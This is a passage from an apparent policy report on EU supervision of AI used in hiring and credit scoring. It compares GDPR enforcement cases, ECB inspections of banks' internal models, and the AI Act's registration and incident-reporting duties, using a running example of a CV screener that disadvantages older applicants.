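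Fines may also influence firms that are not fined. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% thought that a fine against another organisation would influence their own company's compliance. noyb has an interest in that answer, but if it is roughly right, a few well-publicised AI cases could make up for some of the missing inspections.

noyb also traces almost 40% of the value of all fines up to 2023 to its own litigation. The most productive complaints therefore came from a specialist organisation, against services that its lawyers could open and test themselves. In hiring, such an organisation would usually have to find a rejected applicant first, because few countries let non-profits act under the GDPR without a mandate from somebody affected.

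### How long cases take

In most countries with available figures, a typical complaint takes less than a year to handle. The European Commission reports national medians from one month (Denmark) to 12 months. Slow cases make averages higher than medians. The EDPB gives averages of two months in Spain, 5.5 in Ireland, almost nine in Italy and 18 in Romania.

These times cover only closed complaints, so a four-year-old dispute does not count until it ends. According to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, a decision on an unlawful cookie banner can take three years in Austria, where the law allows six months. Firms challenged all 26 of Romania's infringement decisions in court and 23% of the Dutch ones. Challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, at 39%. Across the EU, most challenges concerned procedure.

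From April 2027, a new EU regulation normally gives authorities 15 months to complete an investigation, and up to 12 more in complex cases. It applies only to cross-border cases, so an authority investigating a single national employer can still take as long as its country's law allows.

### Four cases about workers

The big fines on technology companies are less instructive here than four smaller ones for systems that firms used on their own workers.

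| Case | How the authority learned of it | Time to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&M, Hamburg, 2020 | Press reports after a leak inside the company | About 1 year | €35.3 million |
| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | Its own inspections of food delivery firms | About 2 years | €2.6 million |
| Amazon France Logistique, France, 2023 | Press reports and workers' complaints | About 4 years | €32 million |
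| Foodinho, Italy, 2024 | Press reports after a rider's death | About 2 years | €5 million |

The clothing retailer H&M kept notes on the private lives of several hundred employees at its service centre in Nuremberg. From at least 2014, team leaders held "welcome back" talks after holidays and sick leave, and some wrote down symptoms, diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, which also influenced decisions about the employees' jobs. In October 2019 a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours, and the press reported it.

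The Hamburg authority was responsible because the H&M company concerned is based there. It ordered H&M to freeze the network drive, obtained about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned witnesses, who confirmed the practice. H&M apologised, promised the employees compensation and did not contest the fine. The case did not involve AI, but the inspectors' methods would suit one that did, wherever national law lets AI authorities freeze data and question staff.

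Workers in Amazon's French warehouses scan every item they handle, and the CNIL examined the indicators Amazon calculated from those scans. One flagged anyone who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the previous one. Another recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL considered this tracking so precise that workers might have to justify every short break. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data for every worker for 31 days. The CNIL began its inspections in 2019 and issued its decision in December 2023. Amazon challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

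The software used by Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, comes closest to a high-risk system under the AI Act. It gave each rider an "excellence score", based partly on customers' ratings, and riders with high scores could book the best shifts first. The Italian authority, the Garante, inspected the company in July 2019 as part of a series of checks on delivery firms that it had started itself. Because Glovo ran the platform from Spain, the Garante worked with the Spanish authority. The Commission counted only five such joint operations in the EU up to late 2023.

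The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the scoring to its roughly 19,000 riders or adequately checked that the results were accurate and fair. Riders also had no proper way to contest a decision or have a person review it. A Milan court annulled the fine, but the Garante appealed, and in 2023 Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling.

By then the Garante was investigating Foodinho again. In October 2022 a rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence, and the platform then sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. After press reports about the message, inspectors found that the company was passing riders' locations to other firms, sometimes when they were not working, and checking their identity with facial recognition without a sufficient legal basis. More than three years after the first ruling,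 riders still had no adequate human review of automated decisions. The Garante imposed a higher fine and banned the facial recognition.

Only the first Foodinho case began without an outside tip. The Garante had chosen an industry that openly depends on algorithms, so it could guess where to look. A month after the Foodinho decision, it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in the same series of cases. An AI authority could do something similar with large recruitment agencies, although most employers do not advertise how they sort CVs.

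In all four cases, the people harmed also worked for the company, so unlike rejected applicants, they could compare their experiences and talk to a reporter.

The authorities objected to the data that firms collected, how long they kept it, the explanations they gave and the lack of human review. None had to show that a system treated one group worse than another. In the CV-screening example, a data protection authority could fault the employer because applicants were never told about the scoring and had nobody to appeal to, then close the case without comparing invitations by age.

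### Breach notification

The H&M leak was also a personal data breach, which the GDPR defines as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A firm must report a breach to its authority within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected.

Firms report breaches in large numbers. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363. That is about 162,000 a year, more than the number of complaints the Commission reported. Breach notifications give the authorities more information from firms about their own failings than any other channel does.

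Following up on breach notifications is harder. If an official spent one hour on each, the work would fill about 100 full-time posts. Even if every fine in 2025 had resulted from a notification, which is certainly not the case, only about one notification in 75 would have led to a fine. Most notifications presumably concern misdirected emails and similar mishaps that need only a note in the file. Still, security failures are among the most common grounds for fines, and authorities have also fined firms for failing to report a breach.

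The main weakness for AI is the definition of a breach. The employer in the example would have three days to report accidentally putting its applicants' files online, but it would have nothing to report if its CV screener marked down older applicants for three years, because the software would be working as the employer had set it up. The same gap appeared at H&M, where managers had collected notes for at least five years but only the few hours of open access counted as a breach. Even then, the Hamburg authority learned of the notes from the press.

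Another GDPR duty, closer to the problem, requires a firm to assess the effects of a risky use of personal data in writing before starting it, and to consult the authority if the remaining risk is high. Authorities told FRA that they receive very few requests for consultation. Interviewees thought many firms did not understand the risks or know how to deal with them, and found this especially striking among developers of AI systems. A duty to report works fairly well when the event is obvious, such as a stolen laptop, but badly when the firm must first recognise that it has a problem.

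Data protection authorities may soon receive fewer breach reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, and allowing 96 hours to submit them. According to the EDPB, the authorities support the higher threshold and the longer deadline. This is probably because they would have fewer trivial reports to read.

### Should data protection authorities supervise AI?

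The EDPB argued in a statement of July 2024 that governments should choose data protection authorities to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections. It also asked governments to consider them for other sensitive uses that involve personal data, which would include hiring. It cited the authorities' independence and their experience with technology and fundamental rights.

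Germany decided otherwise. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) summarises the reasons in the government's draft. The government wanted to avoid dividing the work among several authorities, which might interpret the Act differently. It also cited the shortage of AI specialists and thought data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation. The federal government's bill placed even the supervision of AI in policing and the courts within the Bundesnetzagentur, under a separate chamber.

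Braun and colleagues, who work mostly at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argue that knowledge of product rules matters less where the state uses AI on people with little power to object. They also reject the idea that the federal data protection commissioner deals only with fundamental rights, since that office already checks how organisations process data and whether they follow procedures. They want the commissioner to help supervise these state uses, as well as biometrics, emotion recognition and workplace monitoring.

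The critics' other argument concerns independence. Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, speaking for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that parliament elects the federal commissioner, who has a separate budget. The Bundesnetzagentur's new chamber consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents, one of whom is in charge of energy, and the government makes the final decision on their appointment. Sombetzki does not want to remove the agency from AI supervision altogether, and welcomes its role as the central contact point.

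So neither critic asks Germany to give data protection authorities sole oversight of private employers' hiring software. State authorities, not the federal commissioner, supervise most private companies under the GDPR, which is why Hamburg's authority handled the H&M case. Giving the task to the authorities with this experience would divide it among 16 states. That is a practical reason to hesitate, because the European Commission found that conflicting interpretations are a particular problem in countries with several authorities.

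The government's point about product regulation also has some merit. The GDPR is aimed mainly at the organisation that decides how to use personal data, in this example the employer. It gives an authority little power over a vendor that only sells the software, whereas a market surveillance authority can order a fix for every customer. Data protection officials told FRA they would like to work under a cover identity, as product inspectors can.

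The argument about scarce experts is weaker. Data protection authorities must examine the same hiring software when an applicant complains under the GDPR, so Germany needs specialists both there and in market surveillance, whichever leads. Data protection authorities might not welcome the extra work. Many told the Commission they were worried about new duties under digital laws, and they have already struggled to find time for their own investigations.

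On balance, the critics have the better case for AI in policing, migration and the courts, where independence from government matters most and there may be no commercial vendor to correct. For private employers, the choice of lead authority seems to matter less than whether the two kinds of authority share information. An applicant who suspects a CV screener may well turn to a data protection authority first, since 68% of people in the EU have heard that their country has one. The Bundesnetzagentur will learn of the suspicion only if that authority passes it on.

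## How bank supervisors inspect the models banks use internally

A large bank in the euro area needs permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) before it can use its own statistical models to calculate how much capital it must hold. Inspectors then visit the bank to examine the models, the data behind them and the work of the staff who run them. These models are never sold, so this is probably the closest parallel in the EU to supervising software that a firm uses only internally.

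### Why banks need permission

Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. A bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The bank can take the weights from the law or, with permission, derive them from its own records. If it derives them, its models mainly estimate how likely a borrower is to default within a year and how much of the loan the bank would lose in a default.

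A bank that has lent €100 million to companies needs €8 million of capital at a standard risk weight of 100%. If its own model puts the weight at 50%, it needs only €4 million, so it has a motive to prefer an optimistic model. After the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, supervisors also worried that banks' models gave different results for similar risks and had become too complicated to check.

### A model investigation, step by step

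Investigations follow the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), which the ECB plans to revise by the end of 2026. The ECB appoints a head of mission from its own staff or a national authority. Every large bank has a permanent supervisory team, whose members may join the investigation but not lead it. The other inspectors can come from the bank's home country, other countries or consulting firms.

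The ECB normally gives the bank at least five working days' notice, though it can arrive unannounced if necessary. Before the visit, the head of mission asks for documents such as the organisation chart, the relevant procedures and data on the loans.

Inspectors get read-only access to all relevant IT systems, databases and files. The guide doesn't mention source code, but inspectors can demand any document on the model's methods and an explanation from any employee. They interview staff, follow a process from start to finish to see whether it works as described, check individual loans and recalculate figures. They also have the bank run the model under past and hypothetical market conditions, much as an inspector of hiring software would run paired CVs through the employer's version.

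The inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), and the bank has two weeks to comment on the draft report. The ECB then drafts a binding decision, on which the bank can usually comment for another two weeks. The decision can set a deadline for fixing a fault. It can also restrict the model immediately, for example by banning its use for certain loans or requiring extra capital until the bank has fixed the fault. If the bank misses the deadline, the ECB can withdraw its permission to use the model.

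The guide sets no standard team size or duration. Assuming five inspectors and ten weeks per model, an investigation would take about 2,000 hours. The 28,480 hours planned for the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance would cover 14 such investigations a year.

### The targeted review of 2016 to 2021

The ECB took over supervision of large banks in November 2014. Just over a year later, it began checking whether the models banks were already using deserved their approval. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes the project and its results.

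Preparation took more than a year. Experts from the ECB and national authorities wrote down how they understood the rules, designed standard data requests and agreed on common inspection methods. They also sent banks a questionnaire to help choose which models to inspect. The review covered nearly all models for market risk, but there were too many credit models to examine them all. The ECB chose those that covered the most lending or showed signs of poor performance, for instance in the bank's own checks or in comparisons between banks. The chosen models covered 66% of the relevant lending.

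Between spring 2017 and the end of 2019, inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Staff from the ECB and from a national authority not involved in the investigation usually checked each draft report, so that similar faults led to similar findings.

| Type of model | Investigations | Share with at least one severe finding (F3 or F4) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and smaller firms | 85 | 95% on the loss after a default, where examined; 67% on the probability of default |
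| Loans to larger companies and banks | 76 | 96% on either estimate |
| Market risk (losses from price changes) | 31 | About 60% on the method for the main loss estimate |
| Counterparty risk (a trading partner defaults) | 8 | About 60% on validation and governance |

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and graded about 30% of them as severe. The ECB issued or prepared 253 decisions, 74% of which restricted the use of a model. It estimated that these restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, banks would need roughly €22 billion more capital to cover that increase.

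Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described this as banks underreporting their risky assets. The ECB gave a milder account, concluding that banks could keep using their models and attributing some findings to unclear rules and to countries interpreting them differently. Both descriptions fit the figures, because a model can follow a national authority's interpretation of the rules and still set capital requirements too low.

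About a quarter of the obligations gave banks less than 12 months to fix a fault, more than 40% gave them 12 to 18 months, and the rest gave them longer. The AI Act allows at most 15 working days for corrective action, which looks short in comparison. An employer can reset a CV screener in an afternoon, but a vendor that has to retrain and retest its model may need months. An AI authority could do as the ECB does and restrict use of the system while the vendor repairs it.

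### Machine learning and recent inspections

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. Banks had asked for clarification, as the ECB (2025) explains. The consulting firm Management Solutions summarises the section in Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026). The ECB expects banks to do the following, among other things:

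- Show that a complex model performs well enough to justify its complexity.
- Explain its results in a way that suits each audience, from developers to senior managers.
- Record details such as the random starting values and the order of the training data, so that somebody else can reproduce the model.
- Test it on borrowers and periods that the developers did not use.
- Limit and justify cases in which staff override the model.
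- Normally include an in-depth review of complex or frequently changing models in the yearly audit plan.

The guide creates no new legal obligations, but banks have good reason to follow it because the ECB uses it when deciding whether to grant permission. Most of the list would suit hiring software too. Banks should also look for sources of bias in their data, but the aim is an accurate capital figure rather than equal treatment of applicants.

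Inspections are harder if a machine-learning model keeps changing between visits. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. None of the 13 lets a model continue learning after deployment. A few did not seem to fully understand how some of their models reached their results, and only a few effectively applied their data management standards to AI. The banks had developed most of the models themselves, so there would often be no vendor to question.

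The ECB has kept up its pace of model investigations since the targeted review. It started 78 in 2024, according to PwC Legal, and these again revealed weaknesses in how banks measured risk and in their IT. It carried out 74 in 2025 (ECB, 2026). Banks triggered more than 90% of these by asking to use a new model or change an old one.

### What an AI authority lacks

On paper, AI inspectors' legal powers to access software are about as strong as the ECB's. The other conditions differ more.

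| Condition | Large banks | Private employers' hiring software in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The ECB must approve the model and any material change | No outside approval |
| Number of firms | About 110 | Unknown, probably many thousands |
| Regular contact | A permanent team for each bank | None planned |
| Funding | Fees from banks, €690 million in 2025 for all ECB supervision | Federal budget |
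| Pressure on the firm | The ECB can refuse or restrict the model | The agency must first establish a breach or a risk |
| Check against reality | Later defaults show how good the forecasts were | Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done the job |

The fee figure comes from the ECB's accounts, as reported by Disruption Banking. Fees are useful because the inspectors' salaries don't come out of a national budget that also funds schools and roads, but an authority with enough tax money could do the same work. Having few firms to supervise matters more. An AI authority could partly make up for having more firms by assigning a permanent team to each of the ten largest vendors of hiring software. It could also examine several products at once with the same data request and tests, as the ECB did.

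Permission is the hardest condition to replace because a bank must tell the supervisor about its own model to benefit from using it, whereas an employer can start using a CV screener without telling anyone. The ECB also asks large banks every year about their use of new technologies, which is how it found the 13 banks for its workshops. AI authorities can send questionnaires too, but they first need to know which firms to ask.

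A recent reform lets the ECB inspect less before use while keeping this advantage. Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to introduce a material change to a credit risk model shortly after sending a complete application, if its own control function confirms that the model meets the rules. The ECB may inspect the model later, and can still require an inspection first in sensitive cases. This resembles the AI Act, under which most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems.

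However, the ECB limits what the bank can gain before inspectors have examined the model, by requiring the new risk weights to stay at or above 98% of the old ones. If the old model gave €10 billion of risk-weighted assets and the new one gives €8 billion, the bank must still count €9.8 billion. The bank therefore wants the inspection, because it can't get the rest of the benefit without one. An employer gains nothing from an inspection of its hiring software, because a CV screener saves just as much time uninspected.

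Banks also know that the same supervisors will return next year. In 2023 and 2024, the ECB issued 37 binding decisions on how banks manage climate and environmental risks, 31 of them with penalties that would build up daily after a deadline. In the vast majority of cases, banks complied before the deadline. The AI Office can impose similar daily penalties, but it will never contact most employers.

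### The cost, and what supervisors missed

Banks complain about the cost of this supervision, and the ECB has partly agreed. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* explains that, under the old procedure, a bank might have to run its old and new models side by side for a long time while it waited for approval. The wait also delayed any capital savings. Banks caused some of the delays. In FStech's *ECB aims to cut red tape for lenders' capital models*, the ECB's Steven Maijoor notes that some banks announced a model change but were slow to send the documents, which made it difficult to reserve inspectors.

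The more serious objection is that approval did not guarantee a sound model. Supervisors had approved the models that banks were using when the targeted review began, but inspectors found severe faults in nearly all the credit models whose loss estimates they examined. National authorities had given many of the earlier approvals. Some faults were basic. In every investigation of loss estimates for household and small-business loans, inspectors objected to how the bank had calculated its actual past losses.

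This objection is partly an argument for more inspection, because inspectors found the faults when they returned with better methods and compared banks with one another. But it should also lower expectations of a single check. If an AI authority examined a vendor's CV screener once and found nothing wrong, that would be only moderate evidence that the product was sound.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

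The ECB is not a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, but the national supervisors that oversee banks' credit scoring, such as BaFin, must send the ECB anything relevant to its work. Under one of the Act's recitals, AI that calculates banks' capital requirements doesn't count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the models the ECB inspects most closely.

A bank that calculates capital from its own ratings must also use those ratings in its lending, as Management Solutions notes. If an AI system produces a score that helps decide whether a customer gets a loan, the score is high-risk under the EU AI Act. BaFin may therefore find that a bank's score already has extensive documentation and a history of inspections.

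The targeted review criticised many credit models for having too little "discriminatory power", the supervisors' term for how well a model separates borrowers who will default from those who won't. A model can do this well and still reject reliable customers from one group more often than those from another. ECB inspections don't cover consumer protection, which remains a national task.

So far, supervisors' preparations have mostly concerned how banks manage AI. Singh and colleagues found that about half of the 13 banks had a policy or committee specifically for AI, and that some were listing their systems that might be high-risk. The workshops were exploratory and did not assess compliance. In late 2025 it was unclear whether logistic regression, a long-established statistical method used in credit scoring, counts as AI under the Act. If it doesn't, many conventional credit scores will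 fall outside the high-risk rules.

The ECB has made banks' use of AI a priority for 2026 to 2028, focusing on strategy, governance and risk management. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in February on further workshops, which at least one bank took as a warning about lending to data centres. Such lending is a reasonable concern for a bank supervisor, but examining it won't help BaFin tell whether a credit score disadvantages older borrowers. BaFin will have to develop tests for that itself, with the 19.6 posts it has estimated for AI. For the large banks, at least, it can start from the supervisors' yearly data on which ones use AI for credit scoring.

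## What firms must report about their own AI systems

An employer can start using a CV screener without telling any authority, unlike a bank adopting a new capital model, but the AI Act requires firms to report some information about high-risk systems. Vendors supply most of this information, and the duties concerning failures apply only once someone in a firm has noticed one.

| Duty | Who must act | What the authority receives | When |
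|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (Art. 49) | Providers; public bodies that use a system | An entry in the EU database | Before sale or first use |
| Claim that a listed system is not high-risk (Art. 49) | Providers | A shorter entry; the reasoning on request | Before sale or first use |
| Monitoring after sale (Art. 72) | Providers | Nothing unless it asks | As long as the system is in use |
| Serious-incident report (Art. 73) | Providers, sometimes deployers | A report | Within 15, 10 or 2 days |
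| Warning of a risk (Art. 26) | Deployers | A notice | Without undue delay |
| Logs (Art. 26) | Deployers | Nothing unless it asks | Kept for at least six months |
| Impact assessment (Art. 27) | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, lenders, life and health insurers | A completed questionnaire | Before first use |

There are no reporting figures for any of these duties yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that registration has formally applied since August 2026. Incident reporting has also formally applied since then. But deployers' duties and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so firms have not yet had to register or report anything.

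### Registration

*Article 49*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to register itself and each Annex III system in a database before selling the system or starting to use it itself. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the contents of an entry, including the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. Most of the database will be open to the public. Systems for policing and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

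In an afternoon, an inspector in Bonn could list every registered hiring product on sale in Germany. If a vendor's instructions explained how to favour applicants who resemble past hires, the inspector would have a lead before contacting anyone.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirm that only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting for them must register as deployers, so the database will not show which other employers use the product. A public employer must also check that the vendor has registered the system and may not use it otherwise, while a private employer such as a supermarket chain can buy the same software without checking.

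Nobody currently holds a list of these employers, but the authority could compile most of one by asking vendors for their customers' names. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets it demand details of a product's supply chain and distribution. If there were 50 vendors and each request took ten hours, the Bundesnetzagentur would need 500 hours, less than 2% of its planned time for market surveillance.

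An employer that writes its own CV screener would not appear on vendors' lists, but it counts as a provider and must register. The database would include employers that build their own software but not those that buy it. Registration depends on employers recognising that a ranking program written by their data team is a regulated product, and many probably won't.

The database will also omit older software that the high-risk rules exempt, so in its first years it will mostly list new products. Vendors of the exempt software have no duty to report incidents.

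### When the provider decides that its system is not high-risk

A vendor that claims an Annex III exemption, for example because its software only prepares files for a human decision, must still register. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance" in the Omnibus recitals, but they shortened the entry.

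artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* still shows the two deleted items, which were a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider now states the system's purpose and which exemption it relies on. It must write down its full reasoning before the sale, and authorities can ask for it.

That makes doubtful claims harder to find. Suppose 300 hiring products were registered as exempt. An inspector could have read their short summaries in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each. Requesting and reading the full assessments would take 600 hours, at two hours each, and the inspector could not exclude products that nobody sells in Germany. Firms seem to save little work in comparison, since they have to write the assessment anyway.

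The vendor in the example could not lawfully use the exemption, because its software profiles applicants. But an authority would have to notice the false claim. If a vendor wrongly believed that its product was outside Annex III altogether, there would be no entry for the authority to question.

New York City's experience suggests that compliance can be hard to check when firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the employers without a report don't use such tools, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or ignored it.

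### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. The plan belongs to the technical file, so an authority sees it only on request.

Because vendors have many customers, they are well placed to find a bias that would emerge slowly at any one firm. Suppose ten small employers each receive 200 applications a year and use the setting that favours applicants who resemble past hires. Each would invite about two older applicants instead of four, a difference too small to prove much. Together they would invite 20 of 400 older applicants instead of about 40, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

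To see this, the vendor needs each customer's invitations by age group. Deployers must inform providers only "where relevant", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and an employer may not want to share its hiring record with the vendor. A vendor that hosts the software on its own servers can see the scores but may not know whom the employer invited.

Before July 2026, the Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus instead requires guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, because lawmakers wanted to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. Providers will have three months to study the guidance before the rules apply.

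### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

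Age discrimination breaches EU employment law, so the third outcome can apply to hiring software. The provider must report the incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a normal deadline of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people's shared interests across several EU countries.

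The European Commission had until August 2025 to explain these rules. It published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) in September and took comments until 7 November. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had changed the dates.

The draft would help inspectors of hiring software because it covers incidents that cause harm indirectly. One of its examples is a system that rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, where the employer considers only the candidates the system passes. A vendor could not avoid the duty to report by pointing out that a recruiter made the final decision.

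Another passage narrows the duty a great deal, to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action, and data protection authorities, which receive many notices about misdirected emails, would probably sympathise. But the employer in the example invites 20 fewer older applicants to interview each year than it would with fair software, and it is unclear whether that counts as a large scale. If 100 of the vendor's customers had the same problem, 2,000 people a year would miss an interview. That would surely be a large scale, but no single employer would know about the others.

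Whether anything has malfunctioned is also debatable. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as misclassifications or a significant drop in accuracy, but the employer's software favours people who resemble past hires because someone set it to do so. The vendor's file reported that the software treats age groups alike. An inspector could argue that it no longer does, and the draft counts a failure to achieve the documented performance as a malfunction. The vendor would reply that it tested only the standard version. The draft also excludes harm from unexpected errors by users, but a vendor should expect users to choose a setting that it offers.

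The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the vague and undefined terms in the Act's definition. The scholarly article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* likewise questions how authorities and firms could apply the threshold uniformly.

### Why the bias produces no report

Even a clear definition would not help if nobody became aware of the problem. The employer receives about eight applications per working day, one or two of them from people over 50. The software's effect is one fewer invitation every two and a half weeks. The recruiters see a list of good candidates and the vendor gets no complaint, so the 15-day reporting period never begins.

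If a personnel analyst compared the invitations by age and the employer treated the result as a serious incident, the procedure would work quite well. Under the draft, the employer would have 24 hours to inform the vendor and then the authority. If the vendor did not answer within a day, the employer would take over the vendor's reporting duties. The vendor would have to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authority, it could not change the system in a way that might hide the cause, and the draft gives new settings and overwritten logs as examples. The authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures and would also have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

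Article 73 requires providers of systems "placed on the Union market" to report. It does not cover an employer that wrote its own CV screener, because the employer has not placed the screener on any market. But the employer is also a deployer and would have to inform the authority under Article 26.

The other gap arises when a vendor built the CV screener on its own general-purpose model, which puts it under the AI Office's supervision. Under the Omnibus, such a vendor must report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the vendor's country. If the vendor is Irish and the applicants are German, the Irish authority gets the report, but the rule does not mention the German one. The German authority would then depend on the AI Office choosing to share the report or on the employer's own notice.

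### What the users of a system must do

Deployers must monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so what an employer must look for depends largely on what the vendor wrote. If the instructions tell customers to compare invitations by age group every six months, an employer that never does so is in breach. If they only recommend checking that the software is running, the employer in the example has probably met its duty.

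Vendors' instructions may therefore be the most useful documents in the EU database. An inspector could read the instructions from 50 vendors in a few weeks and identify those that never mention outcomes by age or sex. Persuading one vendor to add a check of these outcomes would oblige all its customers to do it.

Even before an incident, deployers must tell the vendor and the authority, and stop using the system, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This threshold is lower than the one for a serious incident, since a suspicion is enough and the scale doesn't matter, but it still depends on someone having looked for problems.

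The logs don't alert inspectors to problems either, because the employer hands them over only on request. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, inspectors may have to ask the vendor instead.

Impact assessments come closer to giving authorities a list of users. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires certain deployers to assess an Annex III system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to send the result to the market surveillance authority. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

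The duty to assess an AI system and notify the authority falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Read literally, the article covers a private hospital's CV screener but not a supermarket's use of the same software.

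BaFin should therefore receive an assessment from each German bank that starts to use a high-risk scoring system, so it does not have to search for users as the Bundesnetzagentur does with employers. But the assessment describes what the bank expects before first use, and the bank updates it only if it considers that something has changed. If a scoring system gradually became biased against older borrowers and the bank did not notice, the assessment on file would not show it.

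### How often firms report failures elsewhere

Medical devices have the longest record of compulsory incident reporting. US manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced device problems that hospitals had experienced and found that fewer than 1% had reached the FDA. Serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones.

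Hospitals had no duty to report at the time, and Congress imposed one only in 1990. The AI Act improves on this by placing duties on users from the start. Even so, the study shows how much information can be lost when it has to pass from the user through the manufacturer to the authority.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports of events between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days. About 14% were late, and two-thirds of these came more than six months after the manufacturer had learned of the event. The remaining reports had no usable date. The study covered only events that manufacturers reported, so it does not estimate how many went unreported.

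For medical AI, part of the problem is the report form, which the FDA designed for cases where a device breaks or a patient gets hurt. An AI device can also become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, and no single patient's case would reveal that. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market from 2010 to early 2023, and concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for judging the devices' safety.

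The drift in the CV screener is of the same kind, so a reporting rate of 1% may be optimistic. Even a low rate is useful, though. If, as before, 5% of 10,000 employers had a serious age effect, a 1% rate would bring in five reports, more than the three or so cases the Bundesnetzagentur would find in a year of random investigations, and reports cost it far less.

### Why a firm might report itself, and why it might not

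The first argument for self-reporting is that firms can check their own systems faster than inspectors can. An employer already has its list of applicants and invitations, so a member of staff could make a table comparing invitation rates by age group in an hour or two. An inspector would need about 20 hours to produce the same table from outside. No plausible budget would let authorities examine every employer, so firms must do most of the checking, as manufacturers do with chargers.

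Firms also have a financial reason to comply. Deployers that breach their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and an employer that knowingly keeps using biased software is in a weak position in court. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, set out the vendor's side of this in a formal model. The vendor's expected penalty is roughly

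size of the penalty × probability of harm × strength of the evidence,

where part of the evidence comes from the vendor's own openness and part from customers' monitoring. The vendor chooses how much to spend on reducing harm, knowing that customers who can't easily switch to another product have less reason to monitor.

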